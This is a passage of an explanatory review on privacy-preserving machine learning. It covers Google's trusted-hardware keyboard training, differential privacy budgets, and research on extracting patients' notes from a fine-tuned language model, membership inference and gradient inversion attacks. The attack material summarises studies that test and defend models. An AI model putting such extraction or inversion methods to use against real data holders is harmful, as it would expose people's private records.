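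Cheu and colleagues met this problem in practice with a system that computes statistics from phones. An analyst has to cap how much one phone can add to the result. A cap that is too low biases the result, while one that is too high requires more noise to protect privacy. The analyst would normally choose the cap by looking at the data, but cannot see the data here. The system therefore estimates a suitable cap from a random part of the uploads and computes the statistic from the rest.

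### Google's system for training on phone data

Google first used this approach in production for statistics. It needs to find new words that many people type on its phone keyboard, Gboard, without learning the rare words that individuals type. In the older method, each phone added noise to its answer before sending it, which gave people only weak protection against a server that looked at individual answers. By moving the counting into trusted execution environments, Google found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. Google Research reports that the privacy budget (ε), which is smaller when protection is stricter, fell from 10 per device per day to about 1.1 per device per week.

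Daly and colleagues extended the design to training in 2026. Their system replaces an older one in which phones computed gradients and the server combined them with secure aggregation.

1. The phone gets a public encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in trusted execution environments and holds the matching private keys.
2. The phone checks that a public log lists both the key service's software and the access policy for this data. The policy names the only programs that may ever process the data and includes the complete training program, written in Python.
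3. The phone encrypts its data, ties it to the policy and uploads it. Its part is then over.
4. When enough data has arrived, Google starts the training program in a trusted execution environment. The key service releases the decryption keys only if the program and the software running it match the policy. The main machine can share the work with others after checking that they run approved code too.
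5. The program trains the model, adds noise for differential privacy, and releases only versions of the model with that protection.

The public log stops Google from showing one policy to the phones and another to outside reviewers. Anyone can read the log, even without owning an Android phone, and can rebuild the software from its published source code to check that the hashes match. In the older system, a phone's owner could inspect the software on the phone with substantial effort, but could not check what the server did. Google can keep some settings private, including how the program transforms each person's data, but reviewers can see how the public program handles those settings and check that the privacy limit still holds.

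A phone verifies the attestation of the key service, but not of the machines that will later do the training. Those machines may not have started when the phone uploads its data. The key service checks them later on the phone's behalf, which also saves the phone from downloading many attestation reports.

The key service also enforces a time limit on each key, 30 days in one of Daly and colleagues' examples. When a key expires, the service erases it, which makes the uploaded data unreadable. Google controls the clock that the service relies on, but phones would reject new keys if the clock were far wrong. If it ran far behind, the keys would appear out of date. If it ran far ahead, they would appear not yet valid, and the service would also erase older keys early. Cheu and colleagues still call the time limit a best effort, because outsiders cannot verify that the service enforces it.

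The key service also stops anyone from running the same step repeatedly. Suppose a program trains for 1,000 rounds, releases the model every ten rounds, and crashes in round 206. The service lets a new copy of the program resume from the saved state of any round from 200 to 205, but no earlier. If the program could restart from round 195, it would release round 200's model a second time with different random noise, and comparing the two versions would reveal more about the phones' data than the privacy budget allows. Google cannot bypass this limit by wiping the service's memory, because that would also erase the decryption keys.

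### Why collecting the data first reduces the noise

The training program limits how much any one phone can change each round's total, then adds random noise to hide that change. The noise must be large enough to protect the phone that contributes most often, so a few phones that contribute often increase the noise for everyone.

Google's training method also links the noise in different rounds. Suppose the program draws independent random numbers z₁ for round 1 and z₂ for round 2, each with variance 1. If it adds z₁ to the first total and z₂ to the second, the model, which depends on the sum of all the rounds, ends up with noise of z₁ + z₂, which has variance 2. If it instead adds z₂ − ½z₁ in round 2, half of the earlier noise cancels, leaving ½z₁ + z₂, which has variance 1.25.

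This works less well when the same phone contributes to neighbouring rounds. Suppose a phone adds g to both totals, and an observer knows what everybody else contributed, which is the worst case that differential privacy guards against. After subtracting the others' data, the observer has

g + z₁ and g + z₂ − ½z₁.

Adding half of the first number to the second removes z₁ and leaves 1½g + z₂, so the phone's signal is 50% larger but hidden by the same amount of noise. If the phone's contributions are many rounds apart, this adds almost nothing to the signal, because the recoverable part of the first contribution halves with every round that passes.

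Google measures the total loss of privacy with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a version of differential privacy that suits this kind of noise. Its budget, written ρ, is

ρ = S / (2σ²),

where σ is the spread of the noise and S is the sum of the squares of the phone's signals that an observer can recover in this way, over all the rounds. Continuing the example with the same halving pattern, S is 4g² if the phone contributes in two neighbouring rounds but only about 2.67g² if the two rounds are far apart. The neighbouring schedule uses 50% more of the budget, and to get back to the same budget the program would need about 22% more noise. A good schedule therefore uses each phone as few times as possible and spaces out the contributions.

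In the older system, Google could not plan such a schedule, because phones took part when they happened to be charging and on wi-fi. It could only make each phone wait between contributions, for example for six days. For an English language model trained for 5,000 rounds, this meant one phone could contribute up to eight times, with as few as 561 rounds between contributions.

In the new system, all the uploads are available before training starts. The English model had 11.8 million uploads and used 6,500 in each round, so the program could go through the whole collection before using anyone's data again. That takes about 1,820 rounds, so no phone contributed more than three times in 5,000 rounds. To stay within a zCDP budget of 0.232, the program needed a noise multiplier (the noise relative to the largest contribution it allows) of 5.16, while the older schedule would have needed 9.54.

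Going from eight contributions to three would by itself cut the noise by a factor of about 1.6, the square root of 8/3. The noise actually fell by a factor of 1.85. The longer gaps between contributions, and a noise pattern that the program adjusted to those gaps, plausibly explain the rest.

After about 5,470 rounds, the program would start using each phone's data a fourth time, and the required noise would increase sharply. Daly and colleagues recommend stopping just before such a point, or fitting the same number of contributions into fewer, larger rounds.

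Most of this gain comes from having the data in one place, not from the special hardware. An ordinary server with the same unencrypted uploads could use the same schedule, but its administrators could read what people type.

### What Google measured

Google compared the two systems on Japanese and English keyboard models. The figures for how many phones took part come from the Japanese model, and the privacy figures come from the English one.

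| Measure | Older system, training on phones | New system, training on servers |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese model: phones or uploads used | 8.5 million phones over 38 days | 17.8 million uploads, collected in about six days |
| English model: most contributions from one phone in 5,000 rounds | 8 | 3 |
| English model: fewest rounds between contributions | 561 | 1,822 |
| English model: noise multiplier for a zCDP budget of 0.232 | 9.54 | 5.16 |
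| English model in live use: zCDP budget | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| English model in live use: training time | 2 months | 3 weeks |

During the 38 days of training the Japanese model on the older system, 35.5 million phones were available at some point, but only 24% of them contributed. The server never gave work to 20.5 million phones, and another 6.5 million received work but never finished it, for example because someone unplugged the phone. The older system also favoured phones that were available often or at unpopular times, so some people's typing had more influence than others'.

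Phones in the new system had much less work to do, so they rarely failed to upload. Most of the available phones that sent nothing had no suitable data. The six days cover only the collection of uploads, not the 3,000 rounds of training that followed, so the comparison with 38 days overstates how much faster the new system was. The comparison still shows how many more people's data the model learned from.

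Google then tested the English model on real users, with 3.5 million phones in each group. The best version from the new system had a zCDP budget of 0.215, about a third of the production model's 0.641. Google had recalculated the production model's figure as if it had used the same noise method, so the difference doesn't come from a better noise method. People typed at about the same speed and changed the keyboard's suggestions about as often with either model.

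With a budget of 0.641, one phone's data can shift the result by the equivalent of at most about 1.1 times the spread of the noise. With a budget of 0.215, the limit is about 0.66 times, which makes it noticeably harder, though not impossible, for an observer to work out whether a particular phone's data was in the training set.

These results come from Google's tests of its own system, which covered one configuration per model. Outsiders can inspect the published code and log to check the privacy mechanism, but only Google has the typing data. Daly and colleagues write in their summary that the new system produces more accurate models, but quality in the live test was equal, at a stricter privacy budget. They suggest that the gain could be used to improve accuracy instead.

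Models trained this way are also small, and Google's have had up to 10 million parameters. Pooling ordinary data in one place allows training a model of any size, but this is not yet possible when the data is kept in protected hardware. Daly and colleagues think that training much larger models may require protected graphics processors and faster communication between machines.

Running a trained model inside the protected hardware is further along than training one there. Cheu and colleagues use a version of Google's Gemma model with about 4 billion parameters to sort transcripts from Google's Recorder app by topic, and the raw text stays inside the protected machines. A model of this size gives better results than one small enough to run on a phone. Apple, Google and Meta also use protected servers to answer requests too demanding for a phone.

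Protected hardware can also strengthen designs in which the data stays with its holders. Meta's Papaya system, described by Daly and colleagues, leaves the training data and gradient calculations on people's phones and uses trusted execution environments only to combine the updates. In Intel's OpenFL, data holders run the training inside such environments on their own machines. The environments keep data holders from copying the model builder's model and let the server check that each update came from the approved code before adding it to the model.

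## The case for judging a design by what it reveals, wherever the data sits

Suppose hospitals A, B and C train their length-of-stay model until it fits their three records as well as a straight line can. Pooled training and FedSGD both lead to the same line, with w = 3.5 and b = −2.67, which predicts a stay of 7.8 days for a patient with severity 3. A line fitted only to A's and B's patients would predict 2 days. Someone who knows those two patients' records, and suspects that a third patient with severity 3 stayed nine days, can tell from the finished model that the third patient was in the training data, wherever the hospitals kept their records.

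Many differential privacy researchers, and the Google team that introduced federated learning, think people should judge a design by what each party can learn from it, including anyone who sees only the finished model.

### Four principles in place of a location

In 2021 Kallista Bonawitz and colleagues at Google proposed a set of privacy principles for federated learning. In a 2024 paper, Daly and colleagues listed four such principles and compared what the earliest federated systems did with what they would like future ones to do.

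| Principle | What it asks for | Federated learning in 2017–2020 | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, auditability and control | People know which data a system uses, how and why, and can control its use | Users could opt out and, in principle, inspect the software on their phones | A readable summary of each computation, and a choice of which ones to allow |
| Data minimisation | Every party sees as little as possible at every stage | Data stayed on phones, and the server combined updates immediately | Data on phones or in the cloud, open only to specific programs, with access that users can revoke |
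| Data anonymisation | Released results reveal nothing unique to one person | No formal guarantee | A formal guarantee that holds even if the service provider is malicious |
| Verifiability | Users and outside auditors can check the privacy claims | Outsiders could read open-source code but struggled to confirm which code was running | Phones and servers check each other's code |

Daly and colleagues' 2024 definition of federated learning follows from these principles, so it no longer requires raw data to stay where it is. A system should leave data holders in control of their data and its uses, and should give the people whose data it is "appropriate transparency and control". They suggest that users could let a third party they trust make some of these choices. They also warn that the label "federated learning" has never been enough to describe a system's privacy.

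The definition suits Google, whose 2026 system would not count as federated learning without it. The principles are still useful, because they expose weaknesses in both kinds of design. A federated hospital network with no further protection does fairly well on minimisation but offers no formal anonymisation. In a trusted research environment, staff may be able to read every record, but someone checks each table for identifiable patients before it leaves.

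According to *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023), some Google engineers could access the keyboard model after each training round, but far more people could access the final version once it was on their phones. Google therefore applied its strongest anonymisation to the models it released.

### What a finished model gives away

A language model has memorised a passage when its parameters give that exact passage a very high probability. Somebody can then sometimes extract it by prompting the model. According to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026), the usual test is to take 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from the training data, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the other 50.

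A match does not prove memorisation, because some passages are easy to predict. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives an example of ChatGPT exactly reproducing original prose that was not in its training data. A fair test therefore needs similar text that the model never trained on for comparison.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, made this kind of comparison using real patients' notes. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with about 9 billion parameters, with three passes over 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of small US family practices. The training took place in a secure computing environment, and no clinical text left it. The researchers then simulated an outsider who could only type prompts and read the replies, and varied how much this outsider knew about a patient.

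An attacker who knew only a patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation and number of children learned almost nothing from the generated notes, which predicted six sensitive diagnoses about as well as chance (average AUROC 0.53). But some attackers knew the patient's name and date of birth, the date of the visit, the doctor and the practice, all of which might appear on an appointment reminder. In 95.9% of those cases, the model wrote a note that copied at least one passage of 30 or more tokens from that patient's records. On average, those notes drew on almost three of the patient's real notes.

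The model also revealed diagnoses. With the appointment details, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. For comparable patients whose notes were not in the training data, the AUROCs were about 0.62 and 0.50, so most of the signal came from training rather than from guesses based on age or sex.

Some details make these results less alarming. The scores cover only the generated notes that mentioned the diagnosis, which for abortion or HIV was about a third of the notes across all prompts. About 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of normal findings. Ronaghi and colleagues also chose patients who had at least one sensitive diagnosis, left names in the notes, and tested the model without the further training that a chat product would get. They present the study as evidence that such leaks can happen and do not estimate how often they happen elsewhere. Still,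 the secure environment worked as intended, and anyone who took the trained model out of it would also have taken text from patients' records.

Membership inference is a more modest attack. The attacker already has a record, or a good guess at one, and wants to know whether it was in the training data. This matters when membership is sensitive, for example if a model was trained only on patients of an HIV clinic. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) points out that membership can also show where somebody received care. But if the attacker needs most of a patient's record to run the attack, the answer may add little to what they already know.

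The best attacks work like the three-hospital example. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles. This takes a lot of compute for language models, so most researchers had tried methods that needed less, which often did no better than guessing. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models with up to a billion parameters.

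With ordinary training, which uses each text once, the attack never reached an AUROC of 0.7. Repetition made it stronger, raising the AUROC for a model with 140 million parameters from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. This raises the risk for hospitals, whose datasets are small enough that a model builder will often make several passes. Doctors also copy text from one note into the next, so a single pass can include the same sentence about a patient many times.

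Hayes and colleagues found no link between membership inference and extraction. Of the 1,000 texts that their membership inference attack rated most likely to be training data, 713 were. Yet an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the easiest to extract of those 713. A hospital that fails to extract text from its model has therefore not ruled out membership inference.

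### What the intermediate models add

In pooled training, the host can delete the unfinished versions of the model. A federated network sends them to every participant, which gives an attacker a series of snapshots. Over the rounds, the model's fit tends to improve much more on a record that a hospital trains on than on one that nobody trains on.

In *United We Defend*, Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven attacks that use such snapshots. They divided CIFAR-100, a standard set of small photographs in 100 categories, among ten data holders and ran FedAvg for 100 rounds. The attacks used a snapshot from every tenth round and reached AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.89.

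The highest score came from SeqMIA, an attack on the model that each holder sends back. Only the server sees these models, and only if the network does not use secure aggregation. When Bai and colleagues ran SeqMIA on the combined model of a group of holders, its AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.70. This suggests that hiding individual updates in a sum helps a good deal but does not remove the problem.

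Differences between the holders' data made the attacks stronger. FedMIA-II, another attack that uses individual holders' models, had an AUROC of 0.83 when every holder had a similar mix of photographs and 0.96 when the mixes were very uneven. At a false positive rate of one in 1,000, it identified 13% of the training records in the even case and 76% in the uneven one. Hospitals' patients also differ, so hospitals are closer to the uneven case.

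The experiment probably exaggerates the risk for a well-trained model. Each holder had only 5,000 photographs, and the final model labelled just 46% of new ones correctly, so it had probably memorised a lot and generalised poorly. Nine in ten non-members were another holder's training photographs, so with uneven data an attacker could do well partly by recognising whose photographs they were. With patient data, that would still be a leak, because it would reveal which hospital treated each patient.

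### A limit on what one person's data can change

Differential privacy (DP) limits how well any such attack can work, including attacks not yet invented. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2026) write in *How to DP-fy Your Data* that its core promise is that the result will be roughly the same whether or not any one person's data was included, so each person stays "hidden in the crowd".

For this to work, training has to be random, so that the same data could produce many different models. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra contribution. Let E be any set of possible models, such as all those that predict more than five days for severity 3. Modi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD*, give the standard definition. A training method A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such D, D′ and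 E,

Pr[A(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ E] + δ.

ε is the privacy budget. If we ignore δ, no result can be more than e^ε times as likely with the person's data as without it. The small number δ allows for rare exceptions. The original three-hospital model fails the test badly because its prediction is always above five days with C's patient and never above five days without that patient.

The budget also limits how much an attacker's belief can change. The table shows how confident an attacker could become, at most, that a particular person was in the training data after seeing the released model. It covers attackers who start out thinking the chance is 50% or 1%, and it ignores δ.

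| ε | Largest factor, e^ε | Starting from 50% | Starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 20 | 95% | 17% |
| 8.9 | 7,300 | 99.99% | 98.7% |

DP does not hide facts about groups. If a thousand patients with severity 3 all stayed about nine days, a private model should still learn this, and anyone who knows that their neighbour has severity 3 can guess a long stay. They could make the same guess even if the neighbour had never been in the data. Ronaghi and colleagues used their comparison group to draw the same distinction, between what the model had learned about people like the patient and what it had learned by training on that patient.

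### Training under a budget

The most common method, DP-SGD, adds two steps to ordinary training and keeps a running total of the privacy lost.

1. Clip each contribution. The program treats each gradient as an arrow and shortens any arrow that is longer than a fixed limit.
2. Add up the clipped gradients.
3. Add random noise to the sum. The size of the noise depends on the clipping limit.
4. Update the model with the noisy result and charge the round to the budget.

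In the first training step for the three hospitals, the gradients for w and b were as follows. The clipping limit here is 5.

| Hospital | Gradient (w, b) | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−2, −2) | 2.8 | (−2, −2) |
| B | (−4, −2) | 4.5 | (−4, −2) |
| C | (−27, −9) | 28.5 | (−4.74, −1.58) |
| Sum | (−33, −13) | | (−10.74, −5.58) |

C's patient can now move the sum by at most 5. Noise with a spread of 5 can easily hide whether that patient was there. Suppose the program draws noise of 3 for w and −2 for b. The noisy sum is (−7.74, −7.58), and dividing by three gives an average gradient of (−2.58, −2.53), while the true average was (−11, −4.33). The model learns little from three patients, but with 3,000 similar patients the sum would be a thousand times larger and the noise no larger.

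Under zCDP, each round adds 1/(2z²) to the total privacy loss, provided that each person contributes to every round and the noise is independent. Here z is the noise multiplier, the standard deviation of the noise divided by the clipping limit. In the example z is 1, so each round adds 0.5 and ten rounds add 5. With z = 20, 400 rounds add 0.5. When the total reaches the privacy budget, the model builder has to stop.

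DP-SGD uses less of the privacy budget by picking a random sample of records for each round, since an attacker can't be sure that a given person was in the sample. Google cannot sample phones this way for training, so it uses DP-FTRL, which links the noise across rounds.

The usual way of adding up privacy loss assumes that the attacker sees every intermediate model. In a federated network, the participants do see them. For pooled training this assumption may be too cautious, and *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model* (2024) describes releasing the intermediate models as unnecessary in most realistic deployments. Mathematicians have shown that, for some simple models, a host can claim a smaller privacy budget by keeping the intermediate versions secret. However, *It's Our Loss* (2024) argues that secrecy brings no gain in some cases with the more complicated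 losses typical of neural networks.

### A record, a person or a whole hospital

In the definition, D and D′ differ in one contribution, so someone has to decide what counts as a contribution. The same ε can give very different guarantees depending on that choice.

If a contribution is one record, the guarantee covers a single clinic visit or a single typed sentence. The patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' data had 14 notes each on average. With δ at zero, a guarantee of ε = 1 per note implies an ε of at most 14 for all the notes of a patient with that average number. At ε = 14, including or removing those notes could change the probability of an output by a factor of over a million.

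Protecting a person means clipping everything that person contributes as one unit. Google does this for its keyboard, so its guarantee holds even if all of one user's training examples are added or removed. This is harder in a hospital network. If a patient has visited two hospitals, each clips only its own part, and the patient can influence the model twice as much as intended. A central host could link the two sets of records, but hospitals that never compare their patient lists may not notice the overlap.

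Protecting a whole institution, the largest unit, would hide whether hospital C took part, but it would need enough noise to cover everything C contributed. A network of three hospitals could learn little with that much noise. With thousands of phones, protecting everything on one phone is feasible because so many others contribute to the same sum.

### How to read a published budget

In February 2022 Google launched a model that predicts the next word for people typing in Spanish. Xu and Zhang (2024), in *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*, call it the first production neural network trained directly on user data with an announced formal DP guarantee. The guarantee covered everything one user contributed, with ε = 8.9 and δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

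The ε of 8.9 allows a factor as high as 7,300 because δ is one in ten billion here, so ε has to cover all but the rarest outcomes. Google also reported the budget in zCDP form, as ρ = 0.81, which is more informative about ordinary outcomes. With this kind of noise, the logarithm of the factor follows a bell curve that, in the worst case, has a mean of ρ = 0.81 and a standard deviation of √(2ρ) = 1.27. In the typical outcome, the released models would multiply the odds that a given person took part by about 2.2. The factor would exceed 10 about one time in eight and reach 7,300 about once in ten billion.

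An ideal attacker would therefore have an AUROC of about 0.82. That attacker would need to see every intermediate model and know what everybody else typed, so a real one would almost certainly do worse. The guarantee is weak but still meaningful. Readers who see only "ε = 8.9" may underestimate it if they think of e^8.9 ≈ 7,300, or overestimate it if they have heard that anything below 10 is fine.

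Xu and Zhang use a common scale on which ε = 1 is strong and ε = 10 is reasonable for machine learning. Google later reduced ε for Spain to 5.37 and then to 3.42, the second time only by changing how it added noise. By February 2024 it had launched more than 30 keyboard models with ε from 0.994 to 13.69. To get ε below 1, Google used more than 12,000 phones in each round and let each phone take part in at most two of 2,000 rounds.

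The guarantee behind the figure does not extend to people whose writing was in the public web text that Google first used to train its keyboard models. It also holds only if Google's server adds the noise. Outsiders could not check this in 2022, but Daly and colleagues designed the 2026 system so that they can.

### Where this view is weakest

Critics can reply that a system can satisfy the definition with a budget so large that it guarantees almost nothing. Modi and colleagues point out that ε = 8 allows a factor of about 3,000 and call its worst-case meaning "dubious". Developers choose such budgets because stricter ones make the model less accurate. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs in ten categories, Modi and colleagues report an accuracy of about 60% at ε ≈ 1, more than 80% at ε ≈ 8, and over 99% without DP.

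One can test how much a model leaks by planting an unusual record in its training data and measuring how easily an attacker can detect it. For DP-SGD, such tests have come within 30% of the theoretical limit under a wide range of conditions, in some cases when the attacker saw only the final model. Defenders of large privacy budgets often say that real leakage is much smaller than the limit, and Xu and Zhang suggest this about Google's models, but a model builder should not count on it. Modi and colleagues made their planted images almost undetectable by filtering out suspicious records during training, without weakening the formal guarantee. They caution that this shows resistance only to the attacks they tried.

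Data holders can run tests of their own. In *FPLIER* (2026), a federated method for genetic research, each holder can attack the finished model to see whether it reveals the holder's own samples. A holder unhappy with the result can block the release and leave the consortium. Such a test cannot prove that a model is safe, but it catches mistakes that a formula would miss, such as a bug in the code that adds the noise.

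Another objection is that DP does nothing about who controls the data or what they do with it. An insurer could use hospital records to train a model that identifies expensive patients, with an ε of 0.1. No individual's record would be visible in the model, but the insurer could still use it against all of them. Daly and colleagues' list covers this under transparency and control, but those principles have no numerical measure like ε, and whoever runs the system largely decides what counts as "appropriate". Location does matter here, because a hospital that keeps its records can refuse the next project by not running the code, whereas one that has handed them over depends on contracts, access rules or encryption keys to stop it.

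Some data holders also have secrets that are not about individuals. Hospital C may not want its competitors to know that its thousand patients stay nine days on average, and a bank may want to hide its fraud rate. DP for each patient is meant to preserve such averages, so a server that receives C's update can still estimate the average stay closely, even with enough noise to hide any one patient. *Toward Efficient Membership Inference Attacks against Federated Large Language Models* (2026) lists a competing participant among the possible attackers, alongside the server. Applying DP to the whole hospital would hide the average, but in a small network it would add too much noise for the model to be useful. Secure aggregation would hide C's update from the server without reducing accuracy, though A and B could still work out the average by pooling what they know. Rivals like these may protect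 such secrets better by choosing their partners carefully than by using any privacy budget that leaves the model useful.

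## How well recovery works under realistic training conditions

In gradient inversion, an attacker reconstructs training records from a model update, usually by adjusting random noise until its gradient matches the one the data holder sent. This worked well in early demonstrations, where the data holder typically computed one gradient on a few small images. Real data holders often train larger models on many records and take many steps before sending an update. Researchers disagree about how much an attacker can recover under these conditions.

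Most of the evidence comes from images, and researchers score the reconstructions in two main ways. PSNR, measured in decibels, compares pixels. At 20 decibels the typical pixel error is 10% of the brightness range. At 10 decibels it is 32%, and the reconstruction is usually useless. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure how different two images look, with 0 meaning identical.

### Why some researchers consider the threat narrow

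In *SoK*, Du, Hu and colleagues (2024; presented at USENIX Security 2025) describe gradient inversion as constrained, fragile and easy to defend against. They attacked a data holder that trained on four small photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. After one training step, the recovered images were near-perfect copies, with an LPIPS (perceptual distance from the original) of 0.019. LPIPS rose to 0.12 after two steps and 0.25 after eight, and Du and colleagues treat anything above 0.1 as unrecognisable.

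More local training steps make the attack harder because the server receives only the total change in the parameters. The data holder computes every gradient after the first at parameter values the server never receives. Knowing the batch size did not help the attacker much. When a holder split its photographs into ten batches, the LPIPS was 0.143 for an attacker who knew the batch size and 0.145 for one who did not. A hospital with thousands of records would take far more than ten steps.

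The stage of training also matters. Du and colleagues attacked nine image networks as they trained over 100 rounds. For one of them, VGG-11, the PSNR started high but stayed below 10 after about round 15. In *CENSOR*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tried five attacks on updates computed from a single image, and most worked only in the first few rounds. One attack kept producing sharp pictures, but they did not match the originals. It inferred the label from the gradient and used an image generator to produce a typical example, so updates from six different bird photographs yielded six similar birds. This would still be a serious leak for a medical scan, where the label may be the diagnosis.

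Data holders often compress their updates to save bandwidth, which can also block attacks. In one of Du and colleagues' tests, rounding each number to two bits stopped the attacks and reduced the model's accuracy by no more than 5%. Their general claim that simple processing is enough to stop attacks is weaker than it sounds, because they counted an accuracy loss of up to 30% as acceptable, and few hospitals would accept that.

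Larger batches and larger images also make recovery harder. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derived an upper limit on the reconstruction error, part of which grows with the square root of the product of the batch size and the number of pixels. Going from one image of 32 × 32 pixels to sixteen of 224 × 224 would multiply that part by 28. The proof assumes that the attacker's search problem is bowl-shaped, which is generally not true for neural networks, so the formula is only a rough guide. The paper's experiments showed the same trend.

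### Modern image models

*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks under conditions much better for the attacker than a real server would usually have. In the main tests, the data holder took one training step on one image, and the attacker knew the image's label and saw the holder's own update. The researchers also looked for images that were easy to recover.

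Attacks on five modern image classifiers, trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, at 224 × 224 pixels, recovered a partly recognisable image only from Swin-T. That image showed coarse shapes and colours, but adding a second image to the batch reduced the Swin-T reconstruction to noise too. Attacks on three object detectors, which locate things in a picture, recovered nothing when the data holder trained them in the usual way.

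Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing through them, and the mode these layers ran in had a large effect on the attack. In training mode, they use the average and spread of the current batch, while in inference mode they use fixed values stored earlier. A standard ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and one of the detectors resisted the attack in training mode but not in inference mode. Valadi and colleagues think the search is harder in training mode because the rescaling depends on the image the attacker is looking for.

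An attack can fail because the gradient contains too little information or because the attacker searched badly. To tell these apart, Valadi and colleagues drew a straight path from random noise to the true image. At each point along it, they compared a step towards the image with ten random steps of the same size. If a random step often improves the gradient match more than the correct step does, the match can't guide an attacker from noise to the image. For the three detectors in training mode, a random step improved the match more in 88% to 97% of the comparisons.

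Five of the seven researchers list an affiliation with Scaleout Systems, a Swedish federated learning company, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. They acknowledge that they tested one image per setting and chose the ImageNet image because Swin-T leaked it easily, so other images might have been easier to recover from the other models. They also warn that common medical imaging setups, with small networks and low-resolution images, resemble the setups they found vulnerable. Hospitals therefore cannot assume that these reassuring results apply to them.

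### Attacks on larger batches and later training

In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) reach the opposite conclusion to Du and colleagues. They surveyed federated learning studies and software to find typical settings, then tested their attack, FedLeak, with batches of 16 to 64 images, models already trained on other data, and up to 12 local steps. The attacker did not have the data holders' batch normalisation statistics or any knowledge of their data.

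FedLeak matches only the half of the gradient entries with the largest values, which tend to respond most to changes in the image. Before each move, it also checks the slope slightly ahead to avoid overshooting. Fan and colleagues argue that the gradient already contained the information and that earlier attacks failed because they searched poorly.

With batches of 16 images and one local step, FedLeak reached a PSNR of 23.4 dB on photographs of skin lesions and 18.4 dB on microscope images of lung and colon tissue. With batches of 64, the scores were 22.2 and 16.1 dB. When Fan and colleagues had each data holder train for 12 steps, roughly one full pass through its 200 tissue images, the PSNR fell to 13.6 dB, a typical pixel error of 21%. Three volunteers judged that 20.4% of these reconstructions closely matched the content of the originals, compared with 0.35% for an earlier attack. Slides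 of the same kind of tissue can look very similar, so some of these matches may show the type of tissue rather than a particular patient's sample.

FedLeak became much weaker when the server received only the sum of two data holders' updates, and it failed when the server received the sum of three, which covered 576 images. Secure aggregation would therefore have stopped this attack in a network as small as hospitals A, B and C, as long as no hospital helped the server subtract that hospital's update from the sum.

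*Cracking Federated Privacy* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examines a different weakness of earlier attacks. Their results depended on the model's random starting values, because some starting values produce gradients with more zeros. An older attack on CIFAR-10 images had an average PSNR of 37.9 with one way of choosing the starting values and 22.7 with another. Zhu and colleagues first match the gradient's overall direction, giving extra weight to its non-zero entries, and then match the sizes of individual entries.

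With a single image and starting values that had defeated other attacks, one attack reached a PSNR of 47.7 on CIFAR-10, compared with 25.5 for the best of six rivals. These scores correspond to typical pixel errors of about 0.4% and 5%. On 224 × 224-pixel photographs of faces, the attack reached a PSNR of 20.6, compared with 14.8 for the best rival.

They also attacked CIFAR-10 models at five stages of training, up to 95% accuracy, and reached an average PSNR of about 33. So an attack can work late in training, contrary to Du and colleagues' finding that attacks work only early on. The average PSNR for faces was much lower, at 14.4.

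The new attack's advantage disappears with larger batches. With 16 face images per batch, its average PSNR was 13.2, about the same as an older attack's 13.4. Zhu and colleagues conclude that data holders that do little computing per round, such as phones, face the greatest risk, and that large systems with heavy local training are harder to attack.

### Why the findings differ

Zhu and colleagues ran FedLeak in their own test setup, changing only what was needed to make it fit. With a single image, it reached a PSNR of 14.0 on CIFAR-10 and 12.8 on lung and colon tissue, although Fan and colleagues had reported 23.1 and 18.4 with sixteen images. When Zhu and colleagues ran the released FedLeak code unchanged, it worked far better and beat their own attack.

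They found two differences that could explain this. The FedLeak code computes gradients in training mode, and it replaces the network's ReLU functions with Sigmoid functions. Between a network's layers, ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, while Sigmoid squeezes every number smoothly into the range from 0 to 1. Guo and colleagues advise data holders to avoid Sigmoid because some attacks depend on it, and modern image networks rarely use it between layers. Fan and colleagues chose realistic values for eight factors, but the choice of function between layers was not one of them. Their headline numbers probably overstate the risk to an ordinary ReLU network.

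Zhu and colleagues' results have a similar weakness. Their main tests follow a common framework that typically computes gradients in inference mode, which Valadi and colleagues found makes attacks easier. Zhu and colleagues also tested their attack in training mode, but with Sigmoid activations. They report no test with ReLU in training mode, the mode a data holder would normally use to train such a network.

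| Condition | Du and colleagues | Valadi and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server | Passive | Passive | Passive | Passive |
| Local steps | 1 to 10 | 1 | 1 to 12 | Mostly 1 |
| Images per batch | 1 to 100 | Mostly 1 | 16 to 64 | Mostly 1, up to 32 |
| Model | Mainly older image networks | Modern classifiers and detectors, and ResNet-18 | Mainly ResNet-10; released code uses Sigmoid and training mode | Mainly ResNet-18; typically inference mode |
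| Data | Photographs | Photographs | Photographs, skin lesions, tissue slides | Photographs, faces, tissue slides |
| What the attacker knows besides the model and update | Batch statistics or a trained image generator, in some tests | The label; batch statistics if shared | Batch size and learning rate | Number of images |
| Conclusion | Limited threat | Recovery improbable for most modern models | Significant threat in realistic settings | Strong threat for single images, weaker for large batches |

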